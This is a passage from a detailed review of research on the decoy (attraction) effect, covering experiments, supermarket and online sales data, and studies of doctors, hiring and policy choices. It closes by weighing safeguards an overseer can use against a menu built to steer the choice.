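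The results for individuals are also hard to explain if decoys do nothing. Testing each of the 55 people in both tasks gives 110 tests. If decoys had no effect, about five or six of these should be significant by chance, split evenly between attraction and repulsion. Instead, 23 were significant, and 20 of those showed repulsion. A non-significant result in a more complicated model doesn't outweigh this evidence, although confusion between the target and the decoy could still account for some of the pattern.

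The logo result is also hard to explain by weak asymmetry alone. The target and the competitor both had evenly spaced letters and the decoy didn't, so most people would presumably have chosen either of them over the decoy. If weak asymmetry leads to no effect, the target's share should have stayed at 55%, but it fell to 46%. Rath and colleagues accept that repulsion exists and suggest that attention to particular comparisons could explain it. That may be right, but their experiments only show when attraction disappears, so they don't establish what makes it reverse.

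Time pressure may also have contributed to the different results. Spektor and colleagues allowed five seconds for each choice, and people took a little over two on average, whereas Rath and colleagues set no limit. Rath and colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure reduced context effects, including attraction, by leaving people less time for comparisons. It could help explain why the bars produced no attraction, but not why the decoy made people less likely to choose the target.

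### How much worse should the decoy be?

With the money bars, repulsion was strongest when the decoy was closest to the target. When the decoy fell short by 2% of the highest possible total, the relative target share was 46.1% in the visual task and 47.8% with the lotteries. When it fell short by 9%, the shares were 49.6% and 49.5%. Spektor and colleagues report that Dumbalska and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2020 study of preferences, where choices shifted towards attraction as the decoy moved away from the target.

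Other experiments suggest the reverse. Izakson, Zeevi and Levy (2020), in *Attraction to similar options*, gave people menus of lotteries described by a prize and a chance of winning. They used each person's earlier choices to pick a target and a competitor that the person valued about equally. The decoy matched the target on one attribute and was 15%, 30%, 45% or 60% worse on the other. In the first group of 38 people, the target's estimated share fell from about 54% with the nearest decoys to 51% with the furthest. A second group of 81 people showed a similar decline, but in both groups the evidence for it became marginal once the researchers allowed the trend to differ between people.

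Izakson and colleagues suggest that a decoy has to be similar enough to the target for people to compare the two, but bad enough for them to notice that it is worse. Moving the decoy away from the target would therefore first strengthen the attraction effect and then weaken it. On this view, a decoy that is 2% worse is too close to the target, while one that is 15% worse is already far enough away.

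This could explain some of the conflict, but the percentages in different studies aren't directly comparable. In the experiment with money bars, 9% of the highest possible total was €0.36. Taking that from a bar worth €0.90 makes it 40% worse, well within the range where Izakson and colleagues found attraction. Yet the bars produced no attraction at that distance, so the format or the ease of adding the bars must also matter.

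Two forces may not be enough to explain the effect. Spektor and colleagues describe experiments by Liao and colleagues in which the effect changed direction twice as the decoy got worse. With consumer goods, it went from attraction to repulsion and back, with repulsion when the decoy was roughly 64% to 84% worse. With shapes, it went from repulsion to attraction and back. None of the simple explanations predicts this pattern.

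A copying error in the experiment by Hasan and colleagues gave one of the two walking-shoe decoys a comfort score of 26 instead of 58. The decoy was still worse than its target and not dominated by the competitor. The relative target share for the shoes was 62%, compared with 64% in the earlier study that used the correct score. Making one decoy much less comfortable apparently had little effect on the overall result, though the two studies also differed in other ways.

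### What an average can hide

In the first lottery experiment by Izakson and colleagues, people chose the target 52% of the time (95% interval: 51% to 54%). Individual rates ranged from 38% to 68%. Only seven of the 38 people differed significantly from 50%, and two of those favoured the competitor. In the second group, the average was 53%, and 17 of the 81 people differed significantly from 50%, including three who favoured the competitor.

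Decoys may have affected everyone else too. Each person saw 256 menus with a decoy, and someone choosing between the target and the competitor at random could easily end up six points above or below 50%. A person with a real tendency to choose the target 52% of the time would therefore usually not stand out. But chance alone would produce significant results for only about two people in the first group and four in the second, so some people seem to respond much more than others.

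The same average can therefore describe very different groups. Everyone might choose the target 52% of the time, or 60 out of 100 people might choose it 56% of the time and the other 40 might choose it 46% of the time. In the second case, an author who adds a decoy for a single overseer has a substantial chance of helping the wrong option.

An average of 50% is just as ambiguous, since attraction in some people could cancel repulsion in others. This doesn't seem to have happened in the film experiments, because viewers differed from one another less than they would have if they had chosen at random. In the rectangle experiment by Rath and colleagues, people differed slightly more than they would by chance, so small effects in both directions are possible.

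People also differed in how they responded to distance. In the first group choosing lotteries, about two thirds chose the target less often as the decoy got worse, and the rest chose it more often. The split in the second group was 61% to 39%. Some of this variation must be noise in the individual estimates, but the best decoy for the average person may not be the best one for a particular person.

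Part of the variation probably comes from how firmly people already preferred one of the main options. Izakson and colleagues tried to remove such preferences by using more than a hundred preliminary choices to adjust the lotteries to each person, but about a third of participants still valued the two options differently.

The tendency also seems partly stable within a person. In the experiment with money bars, people who were more inclined towards the target in one session tended to be so in the other, with a correlation of about 0.44. Izakson and colleagues tried to predict this tendency with rows of twelve dots. They widened the gap after every third dot and measured how wide it had to be before a person noticed. People who noticed smaller gaps, and so presumably grouped nearby dots more readily, chose the target more often. The correlation in the larger group was −0.25, so the dot test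 accounts for only about 6% of the differences between people.

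## Does the effect survive in real purchases and larger menus?

Most people in attraction-effect experiments have not had to pay for what they chose. They usually had to choose something, and the menu seldom had more than three options. Lichters, Sarstedt and Vogt (2015), in *On the practical relevance of the attraction effect*, warned that neglecting background conditions like these makes results hard to apply elsewhere, and they proposed guidelines for more realistic experiments. Lang (2026), in *Context effects in consumer decision-making*, explains the main ones:

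- Choices should have economic consequences.
- People should be able to buy nothing.
- Participants should be plausible buyers of the product.
- The options should look as they would in a real shop.
- People should be able to see how the options relate to each other, including that the target beats the decoy.

### Hypothetical and binding choices

Hypothetical choices could either overstate or understate the attraction effect. *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments* (Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino, 2024) argues that decoys work through quick, intuitive judgement, so people should resist them better when they are spending their own money. But having to pay also gives people more reason to read the menu properly, which they must do for a decoy to influence them.

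In *What really matters in attraction effect research* (2017), Lichters and three colleagues compared hypothetical and binding choices in a realistic setting. The attraction effect was much stronger when choices were binding. This suggests that hypothetical experiments can understate the effect, but the study is the only direct comparison for attraction that Lang lists. For the compromise effect, Lang lists two studies in which real consequences weakened the effect and one that found no clear difference.

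Castillo did not compare paid choices with hypothetical ones, so the smaller effect he found with paid participants doesn't show that payment weakens the attraction effect.

The evidence on letting people buy nothing also conflicts. Lang cites a 2003 study by Dhar and Simonson in which this option strengthened the attraction effect. Gomez and colleagues reported in 2016 that the effect was significant only when people had to choose something. Lang thinks the disagreement may be partly because choices had real consequences in the 2016 study but not in the 2003 one. But Gomez and colleagues did not test whether the effect differed between their two conditions, and an effect can be significant in one group but not another even when the groups barely differ.

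Lang reviewed 460 tests of 15 context effects, published in 30 leading marketing journals between 1982 and September 2025. Experiments have become more realistic since the 2015 guidelines, but in most of them participants' choices still have no economic consequences. Attraction and compromise have the firmest support because researchers have tested them under more realistic conditions than the other effects. This ranking is based on the quality of the tests, so the attraction effect could still be small.

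Lang points out that Frederick and colleagues made the products in their laboratory studies look more realistic but did not make the choices consequential. Their failure to find the effect therefore can't rule it out in real markets, for the same reason that finding it with hypothetical beers can't establish it there.

### Wine in British supermarkets

In *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect in loyalty-card records from a large British grocery chain, covering August to October 2019. After excluding promotions, purchases of several bottles of the same wine and very small shops, they had 3.6 million wine purchases by 755,158 customers.

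The records listed what people bought but not what else was on the shelf, so the researchers inferred each menu from other people's purchases. If three customers bought three different wines in the same shop on the same day, all three wines must have been available. The researchers used only wines with at least 1,000 recorded purchases and menus of 5 to 20 wines, which left 24,803 menus.

Each wine had a price and a quality score, its average rating on the wine-rating app Vivino. The researchers chose 20 pairs of popular wines as the core options. In each pair, one wine was cheaper and the other had a better rating, and customers bought the two about equally often overall, though splits as uneven as 75 to 25 were apparently allowed. As in the tests with drinks, an even split wouldn't show that individual shoppers were undecided.

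A laboratory menu has one decoy, but these menus had up to 18 other wines, which the researchers call distractors. To simplify the comparison, they treated the distractors as a single wine with their average price and rating. They then checked whether the cheaper target, the higher-rated target, or neither dominated this average wine.

When neither target dominated the average, shoppers who bought one of the two chose each about half the time. When the cheaper wine dominated the average, its log odds of being chosen rose by 0.08, enough to raise a 50% share to 52%. When the better wine dominated, its log odds rose by 0.04, enough to raise a 50% share to 51%. The researchers describe the overall shift as roughly 1%. They estimate that moving 1–2% of choices towards the more expensive wines could have added about £19,000 in revenue on these menus over the three months.

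The analysis leaves out everyone who bought a distractor, so these are relative target shares and don't show that a decoy made any wine sell more bottles. The cheaper wine also gained more than the better one, whereas in the 1995 meta-analysis decoys mainly helped higher-quality brands.

Averaging creates a problem of its own, because the average wine can look like a decoy when none of the real ones is. Consider this invented menu:

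| Wine | Price | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Better target | £9.00 | 4.0 |
| Cheaper target | £6.00 | 3.5 |
| First distractor | £14.00 | 4.2 |
| Second distractor | £5.50 | 3.2 |
| Average of the distractors | £9.75 | 3.7 |

The better target dominates the average of the two distractors, which costs more and has a lower rating. The cheaper target doesn't, because its rating is below the average of 3.7. But neither target dominates either distractor individually, since the first distractor has the best rating on the menu and the second has the lowest price. The analysis would count this menu as having a decoy for the better target, although neither distractor is one.

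A second analysis avoids this problem by using the proportion of distractors that each target dominated. The larger this proportion, the more often shoppers chose that target over the other. The estimates imply that if a target went from dominating none of the distractors to all of them, shoppers would choose it nearly three percentage points more often if it was a cheaper wine and less than one point more often if it was a better wine.

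#### Could something other than decoys explain the pattern?

Nobody randomly assigned wines to shops. A chain might stock more expensive wine where its customers are richer. The average distractor in those shops would cost more, so the better target would be more likely to dominate it. Richer customers might also prefer the better target, in which case decoys would seem to help it even if nobody noticed them.

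A related difficulty is that the researchers counted a wine as on the menu only if somebody bought it that day. If unusually many bargain hunters visited a shop, its inferred menu would include more cheap, poorly rated wines, and the cheaper target would probably sell better too. Both changes would reflect who was shopping, even if the wines on the shelf had stayed the same.

The researchers adjusted for the number of wines on each menu, their average and best prices and ratings, and whether it was a weekend. This should remove some of the bias, but their model has no term for the shop or its customers' incomes. Because the effect is only one or two points, even a small remaining difference between shops could matter. The huge sample makes the estimate precise but doesn't remove this bias.

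Other features of the data could hide a real effect. Vivino ratings may not match what shoppers know about a wine, so many may not have realised that one bottle was worse than another. The inferred menus also leave out wines that nobody bought, which would include the least appealing decoys. The average effect could therefore be small even if the effect was larger among shoppers who noticed a dominated wine.

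#### Frequent and infrequent buyers

The researchers divided shoppers by how often they appeared in the menus, into 18,652 frequent buyers and 31,526 infrequent ones. Infrequent buyers showed a marked attraction effect, while frequent buyers were nearly indifferent regardless of which target dominated the average. Frequent buyers may rely on habit or their own memories of a wine, so the alternatives on the shelf matter less to them.

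The size of the difference is less clear. For better wines, the published estimate implies a gap between the two groups of about two percentage points near an even split. For cheaper wines, the coefficient is −1.09, which would imply a gap of roughly 25 points. That is hard to reconcile with an average effect of two points, so the coefficient may be a misprint.

### Diamonds sold online

A dominated option can affect only the buyers who notice it. In *Profiting from the Decoy Effect*, Wu and Cosguner (2020) tried to estimate how often buyers notice such options and how much it affects them when they do, using sales from a leading online jeweller. Diamonds suit this question better than wine because their quality is described by standard physical measures such as weight, cut, colour and clarity, so buyers can compare stones directly.

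UBC Sauder's *Retailers use ‘decoy effect’ to lure consumers into buying pricier products* (2021), an article from Wu's business school, gives the example of a buyer considering a half-carat diamond for $3,000 and a one-carat diamond for $10,000. The site also lists a 1.05-carat diamond for $9,500. The one-carat diamond becomes a decoy for this stone because it is lighter and more expensive.

Wu and Cosguner modelled each diamond's hazard of sale, its chance of selling at a given moment if it hasn't already sold. They estimated that buyers detect dominance only 11% to 25% of the time. When buyers do detect it, the dominating diamond's hazard is 1.8 to 3.2 times as high as it is otherwise. The model implies that the effect increases the retailer's gross profit by 14.3%.

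According to UBC Sauder, buyers in the cheaper part of the market are more likely to notice decoys but respond less, and buyers of expensive diamonds are the reverse. If the extremes match up in this way, the average increase in the hazard of sale is similar in both groups:

- Cheaper diamonds: 0.25 × (1.8 − 1) = 20%
- Expensive diamonds: 0.11 × (3.2 − 1) = 24%

A fairly small average effect can thus come from a few buyers who respond strongly and many who never notice the decoy. But Wu and Cosguner inferred from sales how many buyers noticed the decoy and how strongly those buyers responded. They had no direct record of what buyers noticed, and a model in which more buyers notice the decoy but respond less strongly might predict similar sales.

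It is also unclear how much of this is the attraction effect that laboratory experiments study. Someone who wants a one-carat diamond and finds a heavier one for $500 less should buy the heavier one, and no bias is involved. Someone who knows little about diamonds may also learn from the one-carat price that $9,500 is a good deal. The attraction effect would mean that the one-carat stone makes people choose the 1.05-carat stone over the half-carat one. A faster sale doesn't establish this, because the extra buyers might otherwise have bought the decoy, bought another diamond or left the site.

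As with the wines, nobody set the prices at random. A diamond that dominates many others is usually cheap for its quality and would sell quickly even without a decoy effect, so the estimate also depends on how well the model accounts for value for money.

### Two experiments on working websites

Randomised tests on real customers are rare. Rafai and colleagues knew of only one earlier study that tested the effect on customers in a shop, using baked beans. Experiments on hand hygiene in a food factory also used decoys, but the publisher retracted the paper because of anomalies in the data.

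In 2019, Rafai and colleagues ran an experiment on a flight comparison site. The site normally highlighted the cheapest and the fastest flights above its list of results. For some users, it also highlighted a third flight as a decoy. The decoy was worse than one of the two flights on both price and duration, or worse on one and tied on the other, but it was not worse than the other flight in this way. When the list contained decoys for both flights, the site highlighted one at random. The main analysis covered 146,851 searches by about 44,000 users.

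Highlighting a decoy made no clear difference. About 17% of users clicked through to a seller for at least one flight, whether or not a decoy was highlighted. When decoys were available for both highlighted flights, about 2% of users selected the target and about 2% selected the competitor. The exact rates are 2.03% and 2.08%, but the article's text and table are inconsistent about which belongs to the target. The researchers also split the searches by number of flights listed, time until departure, price, device and how similar the two main flights were. Only one of these groups showed a significant difference between target and competitor, which could easily be chance with this many comparisons.

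This experiment is less precise than its size suggests because so few users selected either highlighted flight. A rough calculation from the published test gives a 95% interval of about 45% to 55% for the relative target share. That excludes an effect as large as the 1982 experiment's average, equivalent to about 59%, but not one the size of the effect found with wine.

The decoys were also already in the list of results, so the experiment tested the effect of drawing attention to a decoy rather than adding one. Users who read the whole list would have seen the same flights in both versions, but few can have done so, since the average list had 38 flights. The length of the list made no clear difference to the result. Flights also differ in airline and departure time, so a slower, more expensive flight wasn't necessarily worse for a particular traveller.

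#### Subscriptions to Japanese artists

Kato and colleagues report more positive results from pixivFANBOX, a Japanese service on which fans pay monthly subscriptions to artists and other creators. A creator might offer one plan for 300 yen a month and a better one for 500 yen. Some creators add a third plan for 1,000 yen with the same rewards as the 500-yen plan. The third plan is a decoy for the 500-yen plan if fans care only about price and rewards, but some fans might gladly pay more to support the creator.

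Kato and colleagues could not force creators to add a decoy plan, so they emailed a randomly chosen group in November and December 2022 to encourage it. Of the 3,485 emailed creators in their analysis, 4.4% added a decoy plan, compared with 0.9% of the 467 who did not receive the emails.

To estimate the effect of the decoy plan itself, the researchers in effect divided the difference in sales between the two groups by the difference in the share of creators who added a plan, which was 3.5 percentage points. This method is standard when few people follow the encouragement, but it assumes that the emails affected sales only by leading creators to add a decoy plan. It also multiplies any chance difference in sales between the groups by almost 30.

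The estimated effect on sales was clearly positive only for the middle half of creators by previous sales, with a coefficient of 5.75 and a standard error of 2.04. Kato and colleagues interpreted this as a 5.7% increase. But they measured the natural logarithm of sales, so taken literally, the coefficient means that a decoy plan multiplied sales by e^5.75, or about 314.

If creators in the middle half added decoy plans at the same rate as everyone else, the estimate implies that those who received the emails had sales about 22% higher than those who did not (5.75 × 0.035 ≈ 0.20 on the log scale). This figure is more believable, but fewer than one in twenty of these recipients had added a decoy plan, which can hardly explain such a large gap. The emails may have encouraged creators to do other things that increased sales, or the groups may have differed by chance. The researchers also excluded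 creators without sales before or after the emails, and selecting creators partly by their later sales can bias a random comparison.

The number of supporters increased, but the average amount each one paid did not clearly change. A simple shift from the 300-yen plan to the 500-yen plan would instead raise the average payment and leave the number of supporters unchanged. Kato and colleagues therefore also looked at payments for the two original plans alone. For the middle half of creators, the average payment rose, with a coefficient of 1.35 and a p-value of 0.049. Taken literally, that coefficient means the average payment nearly quadrupled, which is impossible in the example above even if every fan moved from the 300-yen plan to the 500-yen one.

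A separate analysis without random assignment comes closer to the usual laboratory measure. It compared 10,000 users making new purchases, half of them from creators who added a decoy plan between October 2022 and January 2023 and half from creators who kept only two plans. Before the decoys appeared, users in both groups were about equally likely to choose the target. Afterwards, the odds of choosing it were 1.7 times as high in the group offered a decoy.

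That figure applies to users whose count of creators bought from that month was zero. Each additional creator reduced the odds ratio by about a third. If the count includes the current purchase, nobody has a count of zero, and the odds ratio for someone supporting one creator is about 1.2, which would raise a 50% share to 54%. For someone supporting two creators, it is 0.8, which would suggest repulsion. As with the wines, the effect seems weaker among people who buy more often, although creators who add a plan may differ from those who don't.

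### Several decoys and longer menus

Shops and websites can show many inferior options at once. In *Attraction effect in crowded decision spaces*, Marini, Ansani and colleagues (2024) varied the number of decoys in one experiment and the total number of options in another. Two decoys for the same target worked better than one, but adding more weakened the effect. The effect also persisted in larger menus and, according to the preprint, remained significant with up to five options.

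The weakening is surprising, because two of the earlier explanations predict that more decoys always help. Suppose a menu has plans A and B, plus decoys slightly worse than A in both reliability and cost. In the simple count of pairwise wins, each decoy gives A two more points and B one. A's share of their combined points rises from 50% without a decoy to 60% with one, 62.5% with two and about 64% with three.

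The argument from rankings gives a similar pattern. If all orders of overall value are equally likely at first, and A is better than each of n decoys, the probability that A is also better than B is

(n + 1) / (n + 2).

This is 67% with one decoy, 75% with two and 80% with three. Both accounts predict that each decoy helps less than the one before, but neither predicts that an extra decoy will do harm, so something else must change as the menu grows. People may stop reading every option, or become suspicious of so many bad ones.

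Stanley and Wedell (2024), in *Impact of choice set complexity on decoy effects*, provide some evidence that people read less of longer menus. In three experiments, people chose groceries from menus of different lengths. The attraction effect was significant with 3, 9 and 15 options, but it shrank as the menu grew. Eye tracking showed that people looked at a smaller proportion of the information on longer menus. They also made worse choices and were more likely to pick the option that was best on a single attribute. An overseer who chose among the plans this way would pick A for reliability or B for cost, and adding A′ wouldn't change the choice because A′ is worse than A on both.

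With nine options, the attraction effect was stronger when the menu was sorted by an attribute than when the order was random. Sorting probably places similar options near each other, which would make it easier to see that one dominates another. A long menu may therefore reduce the influence of decoys less if it is sorted.

Marini and colleagues also found that their decoys had no effect when the target was the compromise, or middle, option. Plan A would be the compromise if the menu also included the 99% reliable plan from earlier. People may then already have a reason to choose A, so the fact that it beats A′ adds little.

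The wine data seem to conflict with these experiments on how the number of decoys matters, since a target did better when it dominated more of the distractors. But the wine analysis measured the proportion of dominated wines, not their number, and the predicted gains are tiny. On a menu with ten distractors, going from two dominated wines to four would raise a cheaper target's share by about half a percentage point, and a better target's by less than a fifth of a point. The researchers also fitted a straight line, which would not show an effect that peaked at two decoys and then declined.

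## Do decoys sway experts, and what protects a decision-maker?

An overseer usually knows the field and, unlike most shoppers and website users, has to answer for the result. Few researchers have tested decoys on people in that position. Most hiring and policy experiments used students or online volunteers, and the main study of doctors was small.

### Doctors choosing a drug

In *Are More Options Always Better?*, Schwartz and Chapman (1999) asked 40 internal medicine residents (doctors still in training) to choose a drug for each of three patients, who had depression, sinusitis or vaginitis. Some versions of a case offered two drugs. Others added a third, the decoy, which was worse in every way than one of the original drugs (the target) but not than the other. Adding the decoy made the residents more likely to choose the target.

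This is direct evidence that a decoy can sway people with medical training, but the 40 residents made only 120 choices, one for each of three cases. If half of those choices included a decoy, the margin of error on the difference would be about 18 percentage points, so the study can't show whether the effect on doctors is large or small.

Larger studies of clinicians have tested the effect of adding other kinds of options. *The Context of Available Options Affects Health Care Decisions* used treatment scenarios to test how similar alternatives, rather than clearly worse ones, affected the choices of 155 psychiatrists, 149 gynaecologists and 89 nurse managers. In a 1995 study by Redelmeier and Shafir, 72% of family physicians prescribed a drug for osteoarthritis when they had one to consider, but 53% did when they had two. Altinger, Maher and colleagues have since run a randomised trial on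 the number of treatments offered (*Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*). In *More options, more action* (2025), Collins, one of the researchers, says the newer evidence contradicts the 1995 finding. All the treatments in the trial were appropriate, so it doesn't show how practising doctors respond to a decoy.

### Choosing whom to hire

In *Context-Dependent Selection*, Highhouse (1996) moved the experiment to a simulated hiring decision. Candidate A had an interview rating of 5 and a promotion rating of 80, while candidate B had 7 and 66. According to Vu (2023), in *Attraction Effect and Its Empirical Evidence in Human Resource Management Review*, 80% of participants chose A when the third candidate had ratings of 4 and 80. Only 35% chose A when the third candidate had 7 and 54, which made B the target. The 45-point gap is large, but it compares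 one decoy with another rather than with a two-candidate baseline.

These candidates were presented as pairs of numbers, the format in which decoys have worked most often. A 1999 study by Slaughter, Sinar and Highhouse used video vignettes instead, and *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect* (Connolly, Reb and Kausel, 2013) lists it among the successful demonstrations. If that result is reliable, it is an exception to the many failures with realistic options.

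*The Influence of Attraction Effect on Hiring Decisions* compares people who work in personnel selection with students of the subject. The 98 participants played hiring managers in three simulated selections and chose the target more often with a decoy than without one. The effect was statistically significant among the students but not among the workers. Experience might protect people, though the groups may simply have been too small to tell. A phantom candidate, one who turns out to be unavailable, had a significant effect on the 98 people together but not on either group alone.

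Frequent wine buyers also seemed less susceptible to decoys, but they may have relied on habit or memory, which an overseer who sees new plans each time can't do.

In *Effects of two selection batteries on decoy effects in job-finalist choice*, Slaughter (2007) gave people information from a first round of selection before they chose among the finalists. According to Vu, the decoy had more influence when the first round favoured the target and less when it favoured the competitor.

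The largest hiring experiments used online participants instead of recruiters. *Social Decoys* reports seven experiments with 6,312 people, who compared a warm but less competent candidate with a competent but colder one. Decoys tended to help candidates who went against a gender stereotype, such as a warm but less competent man. The main outcome was each candidate's rated likelihood of being hired, which can rise without changing who gets the job.

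Some of the added candidates were extreme rather than dominated. An exceptionally warm but incompetent candidate made the warm one look like a reasonable compromise, but an exceptionally competent but unpleasant candidate didn't help the competent one. Behavioral Scientist's *Want to Debias Hiring?* suggests that participants were already focused on competence, so drawing more attention to it changed little. When the researchers told participants that the firm cared more about attitude, the pattern reversed. By the same reasoning, an extra plan that draws attention to reliability may have little effect on an overseer who already cares mostly about reliability.

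People can also choose decoys to influence others. Slaughter, Kausel and Quinones (2011), in *The decoy effect as a covert influence tactic*, assigned 50 undergraduates and 24 executive MBA students a favourite job candidate and asked them to add one of three inferior candidates to help that favourite. Participants picked the asymmetrically dominated candidate more often than chance would predict, and in a second study many participants' explanations showed that they understood why it would help. The researchers didn't test whether people who can use decoys this way are better at resisting them.

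Vu found only six articles on decoys in personnel decisions, and called for more research with real decision-makers.

### Policy choices and the wording of risks

The evidence on public policy is even thinner. *Social Decoys* cites a 1997 study by Herne as evidence that policy preferences depend on the available alternatives, but this does not show that decoys sway working officials.

Di Crosta, Marin and colleagues (2023), in *Changing Decisions*, used problems closer to those that officials face, although the participants were 471 Italian university students. In one type of problem, one programme saves 200 of 600 people for certain, while the other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. The same outcomes can also be described as deaths, so that 400 people die for certain under the first programme, while the second has a one-in-three chance that nobody dies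 and otherwise all 600 die. People tend to prefer the certain option in the first version and the gamble in the second, which psychologists call the framing effect.

Di Crosta and colleagues used six scenarios of this kind, about disease, money and other matters, and added a decoy for either the safe option or the gamble. The table shows the share of people who chose the safe option, excluding those who chose the decoy.

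| Wording | No decoy | Decoy for the safe option | Decoy for the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | 70% | 79% | 54% |
| Losses | 27% | 48% | 24% |

All the differences from the no-decoy column were statistically significant except the last, from 27% to 24%. The published test statistics imply that about 13% of answers in the gains version went to the gamble's decoy. Even with those answers included in the total, the gamble's share rose from 30% to about 40%, which violates regularity.

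On these figures, someone who controlled both the wording and the third option could move the safe option's share from 79% to 24%. Students were more confident in their choices when the decoy and the wording favoured the same option, so an overseer's confidence in a choice is poor evidence that the menu didn't influence it.

### Having to explain the choice

Requiring decision-makers to explain their choices could strengthen the effect rather than protect against it, as it did in Simonson's experiments. This fits his 1989 proposal that a decoy works by supplying an argument that is easy to defend.

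In *Context effects on group-based employee selection decisions*, Slaughter, Bagger and Li (2006) found that a decoy swayed individuals and groups only when they knew they would have to justify how they had decided. Vu adds that, under this condition, the effect was stronger in groups. Sending the choice to a committee may therefore not help.

Connolly and colleagues tested the need to convince others separately from the wish to avoid regret. They showed 242 business students a table describing either three jobs or three candidates for plant manager. About a third of the students simply chose. Another third read that they would have to write an essay about their decision process for a graduate student to evaluate, and might also be interviewed. The rest read that their choice could turn out badly and leave them wishing they had picked another option.

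The target's share was 68% among those who simply chose, 76% among those who expected an evaluation and 41% among those who had read about regret. It would have been about 50% if the decoys had no effect. Nobody chose the decoy. The eight-point difference between the first two groups could easily be due to chance, so this experiment doesn't confirm that accountability strengthens the effect, but there was no sign that accountability weakens it. Only about half of the students in the accountable group said they had expected to explain their choice, which may have reduced any difference.

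The students' written explanations support part of Simonson's idea. In the accountable group, 38% mentioned that the target beat the decoy, compared with about 15% in each of the other groups. Of the 53 students who mentioned it, 52 chose the target, compared with 52% of the rest. But they wrote the explanations after choosing, so some may have thought of the argument only then. The explanations don't account for the effect of the regret warning. Students who read the warning mentioned the argument about as often as those who simply chose, but picked the target much less often.

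The regret warning had also worked in a smaller experiment with 62 students, where the target's share was 87% without it and 62% with it. Xiao, Zeng and Feldman (2020) repeated that experiment in *Revisiting the decoy effect*. Xiao's 2021 thesis of the same title reports that the decoy effect appeared again but was much smaller, and that there was insufficient evidence that the warning reduced it. A smaller effect leaves less for a warning to remove, so more participants are needed to detect a reduction. The replication leaves little reason to depend on the warning, though it doesn't prove that the warning is useless. It also provided insufficient evidence that people resist decoys better when a decision is hard to undo.

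Thinking about regret may even backfire. Vu describes a 2018 study by Reb, Li and Bagger in which anticipated regret strengthened the effect when people chose between job benefits. Vu's explanation is that someone afraid of having decided carelessly may look at every option again, while someone afraid of ending up with a bad option may be reassured that the target is at least better than the decoy.

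People's knowledge of the options may matter as well. In a 2002 study by Malaviya and Sivakumar, also described by Vu, having to justify a choice strengthened the attraction effect when people had little information about the products and weakened it when they had meaningful information. In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) found that accountability did not reduce doctors' anchoring, a different bias in which an irrelevant number affects a later estimate.

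An overseer may do better to explain why the chosen plan beats its closest rival. Stanford University News Service reports a similar suggestion from the 1995 research on physicians: after choosing, a doctor should identify the second choice and check that the first is really better. A decoy can make this check too easy to pass. An overseer who likes plan A might name A′ as the second choice, because it is almost as reliable, and then easily confirm that A is better. The overseer can avoid this by comparing A with B, the best plan that A doesn't dominate.

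### Feedback and setting priorities first

In 2015, Ahn, Kim and Ha reported that feedback weakened the attraction effect when people made repeated choices. An overseer may learn less from feedback than their participants did. An overseer who approves plan A sees how A turns out, but not how B would have. A also works 95% of the time, so an overseer who overvalues reliability will mostly see successes.

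Another precaution is to decide how much each attribute matters before seeing the options. The experiment with fractions suggested that a decoy should have little effect on an overseer who has already decided how much each point of reliability is worth.

Stating a priority may not be enough. *Social Decoys* describes a 2004 experiment by Norton, Vandello and Darley in which people considered education more important than experience when filling an engineering job. They still usually chose a man over a woman, even when he was less educated. An overseer who decides only that "reliability matters most" could likewise favour either plan. One who values each percentage point at $2,500 would reject A, because its ten extra points are worth $25,000 but cost $30,000.

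*Social Decoys* also tested a way to balance people's attention. Participants repeatedly judged which of two candidates was warmer or more competent. When they made both comparisons equally often, their preferences between the candidates were less biased. When they compared one trait more often, they became more likely to favour the candidate who was stronger on it, although everyone had the same facts. Equal attention to each trait may help, but whoever writes the review questions could also tilt the decision without adding any options.

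### Deleting dominated options

If a decoy distorts the choice, the most direct safeguard is to remove it. Dimara and colleagues had found the attraction effect on scatterplots, and in 2019 they tested an interactive version that let people remove options. According to Jeong and colleagues, the study provided some evidence that this reduced the effect, but it used menus of about ten options instead of three.

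An overseer, or a simple program, could apply the same idea to the three plans:

1. Compare every pair on each listed attribute. A works 95% of the time and costs $90,000, so it beats A′, which works 93% of the time and costs $95,000. Delete A′.
2. Check the remaining pairs. A is more reliable than B, which works 85% of the time, but B is cheaper at $60,000. Neither dominates the other, so both stay.
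3. Compare A with B directly. A costs $3,000 for each extra point of reliability. If a failure would cost $400,000, each point is worth $4,000 and A is the better choice. If a failure would cost $200,000, each point is worth $2,000 and B is better.

Deleting A′ loses nothing as long as reliability and cost are all that matter, and the overseer prefers more of the first and less of the second. Let u(r, c) be the value of a plan with reliability r and cost c in thousands of dollars. Then

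u(95, 90) > u(93, 90) > u(93, 95).

The first step holds because A is more reliable, and the second because A is cheaper. Neither step depends on how much the overseer cares about either attribute, or on whether the overseer adds the two together. The order of deletion doesn't matter on a longer menu either. If A beats A′ and A′ beats a fourth plan, A also beats the fourth plan, so the fourth plan can still be deleted after A′ is gone.

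The argument assumes that A will remain available. If it doesn't, A′ may be the best plan left, so the program should set removed plans aside instead of erasing them.

It is also better to delete A′ before the overseer sees the menu. An overseer who deletes it by hand has to notice that A beats it, and almost every student who mentioned that argument in the Connolly experiment followed it. The exchange rates that A′ introduced could also affect the choice after it is deleted, as exchange rates seen earlier did in Simonson and Tversky's experiments.

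Deletion can go wrong when the table omits an attribute that matters. Suppose the operators can undo A′ within an hour but can't undo A. An overseer who cares about this might sensibly choose A′, but the program would remove it because the table shows only reliability and cost. Someone should therefore check for other important differences before each deletion. However, an author who wants to keep a decoy on the menu could add a trivial advantage to the table, such as A′ finishing one minute sooner, so that A no longer dominates it.

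The simple rule also misses options that are only almost dominated. It would keep the earlier plan with 95.5% reliability at $120,000, because that plan is slightly more reliable than A. But the extra half-point costs $30,000, or $60,000 per point. If the overseer is sure that a point is worth between $1,000 and $10,000, A is better throughout that range, and a stricter rule could delete the $120,000 plan. The stricter rule would keep both A and B, because B is better at $1,000 a point and A is better at $10,000. It would also delete the earlier plan that works 99% of the time for $150,000 and makes A look like a compromise, since that plan costs $15,000 for each point beyond A. But if the range is wrong and a point is really worth $20,000, the stricter rule deletes the best plan.

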